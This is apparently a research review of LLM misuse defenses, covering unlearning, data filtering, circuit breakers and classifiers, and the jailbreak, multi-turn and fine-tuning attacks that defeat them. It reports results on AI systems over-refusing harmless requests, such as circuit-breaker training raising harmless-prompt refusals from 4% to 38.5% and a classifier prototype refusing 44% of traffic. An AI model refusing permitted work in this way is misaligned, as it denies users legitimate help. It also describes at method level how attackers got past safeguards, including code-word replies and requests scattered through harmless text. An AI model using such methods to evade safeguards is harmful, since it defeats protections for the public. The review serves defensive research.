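Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to pick the correct WMDP answer from an unlearned model's internal representations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran the GCG attack on one biosecurity and one cybersecurity question. It jailbroke the original Yi model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

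These tests now look too weak. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) used a wider range of methods to recover the knowledge. All except fine-tuning left the model's weights unchanged, so anything they recovered must have survived the unlearning. According to Proud and Fram's summary, either fine-tuning on unrelated data or removing a single direction restored benchmark accuracy after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger among those in which at most a few hundred fine-tuning steps undid a defense. A probe can miss such knowledge because it reads only the scrambled representations, and the knowledge may become usable again once they are unscrambled.

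Newer models show the same problem. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their RMU models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. Biosecurity accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on Qwen3.5, from 37.4% to 82.0% on Intern-S2, and from 29.2% to 60.8% on Gemma 4. The training text is unlikely to have taught the models virology, so most of the knowledge must have still been in them after unlearning.

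The risk that a model will relearn dangerous knowledge may be acceptable for a company that keeps its weights private, because customers can't retrain the model freely, but it is a serious weakness for an open-weight model. Li and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their method doesn't prevent relearning once a model's weights are public.

### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words related to dangerous biology. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. The looser filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents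 in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did no worse on subjects other than biology. On WMDP, they scored close to chance when they had to rate each answer separately, but did better when they could compare the answers. Circuit breakers aimed at the same knowledge lowered scores further.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the team tried to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the papers Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning biosecurity. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing defenses. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

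O'Brien and colleagues admit that their 300-million-token attack was fairly small. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. They suggest that finding enough good text on a truly dangerous subject would be harder. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP, even though it covers relatively safe material.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, which suggests that filtering and circuit breakers work well together. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself, although a person with the same tool could find them without the model.

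### Newer ways to keep knowledge out

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 521 million parameters, this reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, while reducing ability in biology less. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), tests on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters showed that filtering has a larger effect on bigger models.

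*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses medicine, but trains the model against some of the text that the filter removes. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step lowers the probability that the model assigns to medical documents. The paper measures how much medical text an attacker needs to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens.

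| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering plus suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression during training multiplies the attacker's work by about 20, and this advantage grows with model size. But two million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, which is easy to collect for medicine. Filtering alone also looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies' token counts aren't comparable because they used different subjects and model sizes, and predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about it.

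Other researchers let the model learn the dangerous material, but try to confine it to parameters they can later remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this from the start of training by assigning a set of parameters to the unwanted subject. Even unlabeled documents about the subject mostly changed those parameters. This could be useful for large collections of text, where labels always contain mistakes.

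Jin and colleagues try to do the same for models that have already been trained. Their three models each contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer and trains the router to send hazardous text to them. Only the new experts learn from that text, while the original experts train on ordinary text without the new ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to remove hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the model. Approved users can receive a version that keeps the new experts.

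REX reduced biosecurity accuracy to between 29.6% and 33.6%. Most of the loss in general knowledge was again in subjects close to the target. Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline. After the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning that largely undid RMU, biosecurity accuracy rose to 42.8% on Qwen3.5, 55.0% on Intern-S2 and 41.3% on Gemma 4.

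However, the comparison with RMU isn't quite fair. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU models directly, as anyone who downloaded them could. They fine-tuned the REX models with the extra experts attached, which an outsider wouldn't have, and then removed those experts. The result shows that a developer can continue training the full model before release without much of the knowledge spreading back, but not how well the released model would resist someone else's training.

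Proud and Fram are pessimistic about changing finished models at all. They looked for a method that would remove an ability, resist attempts to restore it, and leave related skills intact. On models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, none of the methods they tried did all three.

### Why hate and fraud leave little to remove

Knowledge of how to modify a virus comes from a small number of specialist documents with a distinctive vocabulary, which is why a word list could find so much of it. A model that has never read those documents can't easily work out their contents. But writing a scam email takes hardly any special knowledge, and a model can learn to do it from genuine invoices, customer service messages and advertisements. Filtering out all of those would leave the model unable to do ordinary office work.

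Fraud and manipulation depend more on skills than on facts, and skills seem harder to remove without damaging related ones. Proud and Fram tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model forget the programming language Perl while keeping Python and Bash. When they edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five later runs, the damage to Bash exceeded their limit before they had removed enough Perl. When they added Bash to the material the training was meant to preserve, the same thing happened in all five new runs. Editing a single layer did less damage, but eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability.

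Facts about film directors were easier to remove without harming related knowledge. Perl was hard to separate from Bash, so persuasive lies are likely to be even harder to separate from other persuasive writing.

Filtering has also worked poorly on hateful and other harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that an earlier study had trained on data with such content filtered out. On average, the filtered models were only slightly harder to retrain for harmful behavior than unfiltered ones, and they were particularly vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful replies. A model can learn what an insult looks like from a few examples, though it can't learn virology that way.

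O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. Two earlier studies found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made models less robust to attacks, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behavior to avoid it. Circuit breakers, which suppress harmful responses, did protect the models in O'Brien and colleagues' test, although removing harmful text had not worked.

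## Retesting the defenses with stronger attackers

Much of the optimism about circuit breakers comes from results on HarmBench. Zou and colleagues tested their models with plain requests and nine kinds of attack, then averaged the ten success rates. Representation rerouting lowered the average from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. The table shows three of the attacks and the overall average.

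| Attack success | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with rerouting | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with rerouting | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

R2D2 did well against GCG, the attack its developers had trained it on, but PAIR and TAP-Transfer still succeeded most of the time. The requests were the same in all three tests, so the gap comes from the attacks. (R2D2 started from a differently trained model, so the comparison with the Mistral column is inexact.)

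Rerouting, which doesn't train against any particular attack, held up much better against PAIR and TAP-Transfer. Cygnet, a Llama 3 model that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations, did even better. Only one attack succeeded against it, and it fed the model optimized vectors instead of text. But all three attacks in the table are older than rerouting, so nobody designed them to defeat it.

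### Experienced human testers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues checked whether such scores would hold up in an ordinary chat, where a user can send one message after another. They hired experienced testers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. The testers attacked four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defense: representation rerouting, latent adversarial training, Cygnet's combination of methods, and DeRTa, a form of refusal training that also covers later parts of a harmful reply.

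The testers worked on 240 HarmBench behaviors, excluding those about copyright. They could not see the model's weights or output probabilities, and each had at most 30 minutes per behavior. Up to three people tried each behavior, without seeing one another's attempts. An attack counted only if the tester, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful. GPT-4o rejected 6–12% of the jailbreaks reviewers had accepted, so the success rates for the human attackers are probably slightly too low.

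For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks on the same behaviors. The combined rate in the table counts a behavior if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers | Human lead over combined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 43.4 points |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 65.4 points |
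| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 19.6 points |
| Cygnet | 0% (published) | 0% (published) | 70.4% | Not directly comparable |

Cygnet's zeros come from Zou and colleagues' own tests, where the model may have had different hidden instructions. The human figure would also rise to 77.5% if it included jailbreaks that worked only after Cygnet's circuit breaker had tripped.

Cygnet looked safer than the model with rerouting alone under automated attacks, but human testers broke it more often, by 18.7 points. That gap is about four times its standard error, so the choice of behaviors is unlikely to explain it. However, the group of testers changed from one defense to the next, and some testers may have been more skilled than others.

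The study doesn't show how much of the human advantage came from having several turns. More than 91% of the successful HarmBench attacks used more than one message, but people also had other advantages, such as control over the randomness of the model's replies. Two of the automated attacks had access to the model's weights, which the human testers did not. Human testing also costs far more. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. Still, successful attacks took only 13 to 17 minutes on average, and a determined user could easily spend that long.

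The testers did not attack the original Llama 3, so we can't tell how much protection the defenses still provided. Rerouting cut their success rate by 43 percentage points if they would have succeeded on 95% of behaviors without any defense, but by only eight points if they would have succeeded on 60%. One tester who knew the ordinary Llama 3 thought the version with latent adversarial training was only slightly harder to break.

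### The test on unlearned biology

Li and colleagues also had people try to recover knowledge that RMU was supposed to have removed from Llama 3 8B. They made 43 WMDP biosecurity questions open-ended so that testers couldn't succeed by guessing among four choices. The testers' success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best automated attack, and 25.6 points (11 questions) higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. But they succeeded less often than they did against any of the four HarmBench defenses.

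Li and colleagues say that readers should not compare the two rates, because they ran the tests differently. The rates therefore don't show that defenses work better on a narrow target than on a broad one. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so the team removed the time limit. The testers chose which questions to attempt, and the team stopped after a total of 240 hours. The researchers also graded every answer by hand, because the HarmBench grading instructions don't suit technical biology.

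The lower rate may therefore reflect the testers' lack of expertise more than the strength of RMU. Anyone can tell whether a chatbot has written a threatening message, but steering a conversation toward a virology answer and recognizing that answer takes training. The two tests also used different defenses, so even identical procedures would not have isolated the effect of the target.

### Later adaptive retests

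Later researchers designed attacks around particular defenses:

- Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, gave the attacker full access to the two circuit-breaker models and raised attack success from 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%, the same rate as on the undefended models.
- Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench.
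- Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, raised average attack success from a reported 0% to 46.2% against a detector that reads internal representations, though their own replacement held their best adaptive attack to 7%.
- *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that its defense stopped nearly all static and adaptive attacks on most of five reasoning models, using HarmBench behaviors left out of training.
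- *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that its strongest adaptive attack succeeded between 5% and 9% of the time on three Anthropic models.

So not every defense fails under adaptive attack. But the two strongest results for specific methods, the 7% and the near-total protection on reasoning models, come from the teams that designed the defenses. Circuit breakers also looked strong until outsiders tested them. As Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defense doesn't prove that it is robust.

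Other researchers also found that the original tests had understated how often circuit-breaker training makes models refuse harmless prompts. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) reported that refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from 4% to 38.5% after the training. The X-Boundary tests showed a similar rise for Llama.

### The same harms with a different attack

Most of these retests kept HarmBench's harms and changed only the attack, so they provide little evidence about whether defenses transfer from one harm to another. Attack success against rerouting rose from 8.3% to 51.7% on the same 240 behaviors. The suffix attacks on "purple" had a similar result, even though that rule is as clear as a rule can be. An unclear policy therefore can't be the main reason for either failure.

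The retests refute the claim that these defenses are robust to unforeseen attacks. They also matter to a developer with a broad policy, because almost any such policy covers HarmBench's behaviors. But HarmBench mostly leaves out the disputed parts of such a policy, and a defense that fails on HarmBench's behaviors might do better, worse or equally badly on those parts.

Nasr and colleagues come closer to comparing targets, since they also tested a defense on a very clearly defined one. StruQ is meant to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking over a model, and in this test the attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase. The attack succeeded every time, as it had against circuit breakers on HarmBench. Because the defenses differed and both failed completely, these results can't show whether one target was harder to protect than the other.

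### One attacker, ten harms

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a small experiment by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, on the original Llama 3 8B and the version with circuit breakers. Each attack allowed at most ten turns and ten chances to back up and try again. The researchers chose ten harmful requests that both models' training was meant to cover, and planned 20 attacks per request on each model.

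Overall success fell only from 64.2% to 54.2%. The table groups the requests by whether they ask for instructions or for another kind of harmful writing. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not group them this way.

| Harm requested | Original model | With circuit breakers | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | | | |
| Incendiary device | 55.6% | 7.1% | 48.5 |
| Card fraud | 72.2% | 56.2% | 16.0 |
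| Murder | 37.5% | 23.1% | 14.4 |
| Dangerous pathogen | 66.7% | 62.5% | 4.2 |
| Illegal drug | 23.5% | 23.1% | 0.4 |
| Illegal firearm conversion | 52.9% | 62.5% | −9.6 |
| **Other writing** | | | |
| Promotion of self-harm | 68.8% | 38.5% | 30.3 |
| Phishing email | 83.3% | 75.0% | 8.3 |
| Sexual exploitation of children | 100% | 94.4% | 5.6 |
| Hate propaganda | 76.5% | 72.2% | 4.3 |

The average reduction was 12.3 points for instructions and 12.1 points for the other writing. If circuit breakers mainly protected against harms that depend on a limited body of knowledge, the reduction for instructions should have been clearly larger. The samples are small, though, so the true difference could be almost 20 points. Some attacks also seem to have gone uncounted, since 7.1% is one in 14 and can't be a share of 20. Only the reduction for the incendiary device is too large to explain easily by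 chance.

With circuit breakers, the model gave drug instructions in 23.1% of attacks and hate propaganda in 72.2%. But the original model gave drug instructions in 23.5% of attacks, so the defense added almost no protection there. Without the original model as a control, the lower drug figure would have looked like evidence that circuit breakers work better on a technical target.

The experiment was also limited to overtly harmful requests, so it didn't test disputed cases such as a biased loan decision. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the scores from the model judging the attacks didn't always match their definition of success, and its mistakes may have been more common for some harms than others.

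### Why a conversation can get past the defense

Bullwinkel and colleagues also investigated why circuit breakers did so much worse in conversations than in single-turn tests. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless replies using the defended model's internal representations. It was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful replies from five successful multi-turn attacks they had carried out by hand. As they included more of the earlier conversation, the classifier usually labeled less of the same reply as harmful.

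Rerouting assumes that a harmful reply looks much the same inside the model after any prompt, but that assumption seems to fail here. In the training examples, harmful text followed short requests, so the same text at the end of a long conversation can fall outside the definition of harm that the defense learned. A defense's definition of a harm can therefore have gaps even when the harm itself is clear.

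*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three models under three kinds of multi-turn attack and reached a somewhat different conclusion from Bullwinkel and colleagues. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on, especially for detectors built from multi-turn examples. However, the signal for harmfulness was only weakly related to the one that seemed to go with refusal. Both findings could be right, because Husieva and Alvarez looked at the user's messages while Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez did not test any defenses.

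Both studies suggest that training on conversations should help. It did in the X-Boundary experiment, but it also caused many more false refusals, so closing this gap involves a tradeoff even when the list of forbidden harms stays the same.

### Other results by category

Larger tests don't agree on which harms are hardest to protect against. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight systems with and without jailbreaks, using 24 requests for each of 11 hazards. Jailbreaks raised the overall rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, with the largest increases for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Weapons instructions are one of the clearer targets on the list, so we would expect the opposite if vagueness were the main weakness. The increase for weapons may be large partly because the systems rarely gave unsafe replies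 about them without a jailbreak, which left more room for the rate to rise.

The benchmark used known, single-turn attacks and didn't compare particular defenses. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe.

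*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) used an automated multi-turn attack on ten models. The weakest models failed in nearly every category, but the more resistant MiniMax M2 complied with 10% of requests about violence and 70% of those about privacy. Developers may train models more heavily against some categories of harm than others, which would fit this result. The test didn't include a version of MiniMax M2 without safety training, so it doesn't show what any one defense contributed.

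The pattern across harm categories can also depend on the attacker. In the human study, harassment was among the categories that were harder for automated attacks than for people. A developer relying on automated attacks might have concluded that the defenses were especially good at stopping harassment.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure transfer directly by training one copy of a model to defend against a crisp target, such as bomb instructions judged by a strict rubric, and another to defend against a broad one, such as a full hate speech policy. They would then attack both copies and a third, undefended copy in the same way on both targets. Testing the bomb-trained copy on hate speech would show whether its protection extends to a target it wasn't trained on (held-out transfer). Comparing how much each trained copy improves on the undefended one on its own target would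 show whether the method works as well for the broad policy (method transfer).

The undefended copy matters because one target may be easier to attack even without the defense. Suppose a defense cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 20% on bombs and from 90% to 40% on hate speech. Attacks still succeed twice as often on hate speech, but the defense lowered the rate more there, by 50 percentage points compared with 30 on bombs. The relative reductions are similar, 56% for hate speech and 60% for bombs. The researchers would need to decide in advance which measure to use to judge transfer.

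They would also need to repeat the attacks and use more than one kind of attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared independent runs of one attack on an undefended model. The requests that succeeded in one run only partly matched those in another, with a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also found that a safety classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second attack still succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the first one's search budget. Testing with only the first attack would have made the classifier look far stronger.

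Researchers should use the same budget for both targets and record success at several points, such as after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If they record only the final result, a strong attacker may reach 100% on both targets, which would hide any difference in effort. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that multi-turn studies also report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker must complete a task.

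Human judges should grade the replies for both targets without knowing which copy produced them. For hate speech, the test should keep the requests that judges disagree about and report them separately, since removing them would make the broad target more clear-cut. The test should also include permitted requests close to each target, to detect a copy that refuses everything.

Such a test would have to be large. The quantity of interest is the difference between two gains, each of which is itself a difference between two success rates. With n requests for each combination of model and target, and treating the four samples as independent, the standard error is at most

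√(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n.

With 240 requests, as in the human study, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points could require about 780 requests for each target, more than HarmBench contains.

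## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies guard their AI products against some harms much more heavily than others, which allows a loose comparison between narrow targets and broad harm policies. Biological weapons are among the most heavily guarded subjects. If testers find it much harder to get help with a biological weapon than with fraud, the reason may be that narrow targets are easier to defend, or that companies put more effort into guarding against biological weapons.

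### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed separate classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the method, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the system should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals.

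A model without safety training used the list to write example requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic's researchers translated and reworded the examples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. At each token, the second classifier estimates whether the full reply will be harmful, and it can stop the reply partway. The user can therefore watch the reply appear, which wasn't possible with the output filter for "purple". To cover a different harm, a developer writes a new list and generates new examples.

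The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) on ten CBRN questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained that much detail on more than six questions. When the team required full detail, no report met the standard on more than five.

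On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% with both classifiers added. The classifiers provided nearly all the protection. The 16% rate is low, probably because testers had changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model's answers no longer counted as successful attacks.

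Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than the defense. Testers reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or obtained answers that scored points through length. OpenAI's researchers ran into a similar mismatch with misuse requests, so a narrow subject doesn't guarantee reliable grading. The ten questions also varied widely in difficulty, although the subject and the defense were the same. At the half-detail standard, the hardest appeared in four successful reports and the easiest in more than 30.

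The prototype was far too strict for a real product, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. A later, more selective version covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. False refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry. In automated tests, this version cut jailbreak success from 86% to less than 5%.

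The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when the team applied it to the full range of CBRN weapons. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.38-point increase, but we expect a defense with a wider target to block more legitimate requests.

### A cheaper version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes two ways to bypass the original system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model reply in code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. A classifier that reads only the reply can't recognize every such code, as Glukhov and colleagues predicted on theoretical grounds.

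Anthropic's researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and reply together, as the bomb-study classifier does. They found that it worked without a separate output classifier. To save compute, they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations the model already computes while writing its reply.

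The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost of the classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
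| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

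No tester in the program found a jailbreak that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. But experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The program's result therefore overstated that system's robustness, and a similar group of experts might also break the final one.

### From weapons to hacking

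Both papers focus on CBRN weapons, where few users have a legitimate reason to ask for the forbidden details. Cyber misuse would be a harder test, because security staff look for weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them and study malware as part of their jobs.

The classifiers' low refusal rates may not carry over to hacking. A rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology or chemistry and all the refusals fall among them. The classifier would then block 5% of those requests. If a cyber classifier also blocked 5% of programming requests, and those made up 30% of traffic, it would block 1.5% of all requests. That is 30 times as many, only because programming requests are more common in this example.

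A developer could loosen the cyber classifier to bring the overall rate back down, but more attacks would get through. Safe-completion training partly avoids this tradeoff because the model can give a limited answer, while a classifier can only allow or block. With either approach, the developer still has to decide how much help with an exploit is too much.

### Three Claude releases

Attacks on successive Claude models show how protection against hacking changed relative to protection against other harms. In the red-team study *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest attack succeeded between 5% and 9% of the time.

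All three models were tested against two attacks. TAP tries many rewrites of a prompt, guided by the model's replies, while PAP rewords each request once as a persuasive appeal. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful. The combined success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5, but 8.19% on Fable 5.1, a minor update to Fable 5. The table shows eight of the ten harm categories, with some rates calculated from the published counts.

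| Harm category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical safety, including self-harm | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Bad advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Misinformation and political harm | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Bias, hate and harassment | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
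| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, attack success fell by 97% for cybersecurity but by only about a fifth for bias, hate and harassment. Fable 5.1 then kept most of the cybersecurity gain but became much weaker on crime and hate. Protection evidently doesn't change uniformly across a policy, so a company can't assume that a fix for one harm has helped with the others.

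The cybersecurity result also shows that attack success rates can be very low in a subject where many requests are dual-use. Only four of roughly 1,450 attempts succeeded against Fable 5. But Franco measured only harmful requests, so the model may have achieved this partly by refusing legitimate security work.

Fable 5 gave an empty reply to 44% of the attack prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Franco treats these as refusals and says the study did not model companies' production filters. But models usually refuse in words, so something outside the model may have blocked some replies. Among prompts that did get a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and slightly more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). PAP's success rates still differed clearly, at 3.1% against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

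Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model than the other two, which may have inflated its rates. The newer attacker can't easily explain the whole pattern, because TAP's success on child safety fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. The ranking of the two weaker models also depends on how many of the judges' five votes an attack needs to count as a success. If it needed only one, Opus 4.8 would have the highest rate, at 10.4%, compared with 9.9% for Fable 5.1.

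None of the study's 55 subcategories is devoted to biological or chemical weapons, the subject of Anthropic's classifiers. The study therefore can't show whether Anthropic had better protection against misuse involving these weapons than against the other harms its policy covers.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after release, measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute's testers found one for every system they examined.

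The testers broke one system's defenses against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a method that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new method. But they often found the same systems much easier to jailbreak for other harms. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

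This is the clearest evidence that products protect against a narrow, high-priority harm better than they enforce the rest of a policy. A company's best result may therefore be weak evidence about its other safeguards. Someone who saw only the biology test might assume that attackers need most of a working day to get any forbidden content, when they can get other kinds in minutes.

The expert time needed to break a defense can change, though. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the next attack may take much less expert time.

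### Open models by hazard

Anyone can run open-weight models without a company's external filters, which makes them a useful contrast. The table shows average results for eight such models from the MLCommons tests by Maple and colleagues.

| Hazard | Unsafe replies to plain requests | Unsafe replies under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
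| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.3% | 16.9% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| Defamation | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Privacy | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

When users ask plainly, the models are much safer on weapons than on hate. This could be because weapons requests are easier to recognize or because developers train harder on them. Most of the difference disappears with jailbreaks, which narrow the spread in rates from almost 19 points to eight and leave weapons near the middle.

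If weapons requests were inherently easier to block, we would expect some of that advantage to remain under the jailbreaks. The contrast with the institute's results suggests that much of the products' extra protection comes from added safeguards, such as classifiers for a particular subject. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different models, attacks and measures of success.

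The automated judge is another reason for caution. On a set of 859 replies that people had labeled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of replies, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. It must therefore have flagged a smaller share of safe replies in the full test, perhaps because that test contained more plain refusals. Since the judge's accuracy changed that much between two sets of replies, it could also differ between hate and weapons, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

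### Why protection differs between harms

The best-supported explanation is investment. The institute's two biology tests covered the same kind of harm, yet one system took about 40 times as long to break as the other. The institute attributes such differences mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing their defenses. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). It also notes that some monitoring models cover only one category of misuse, leaving the others exposed.

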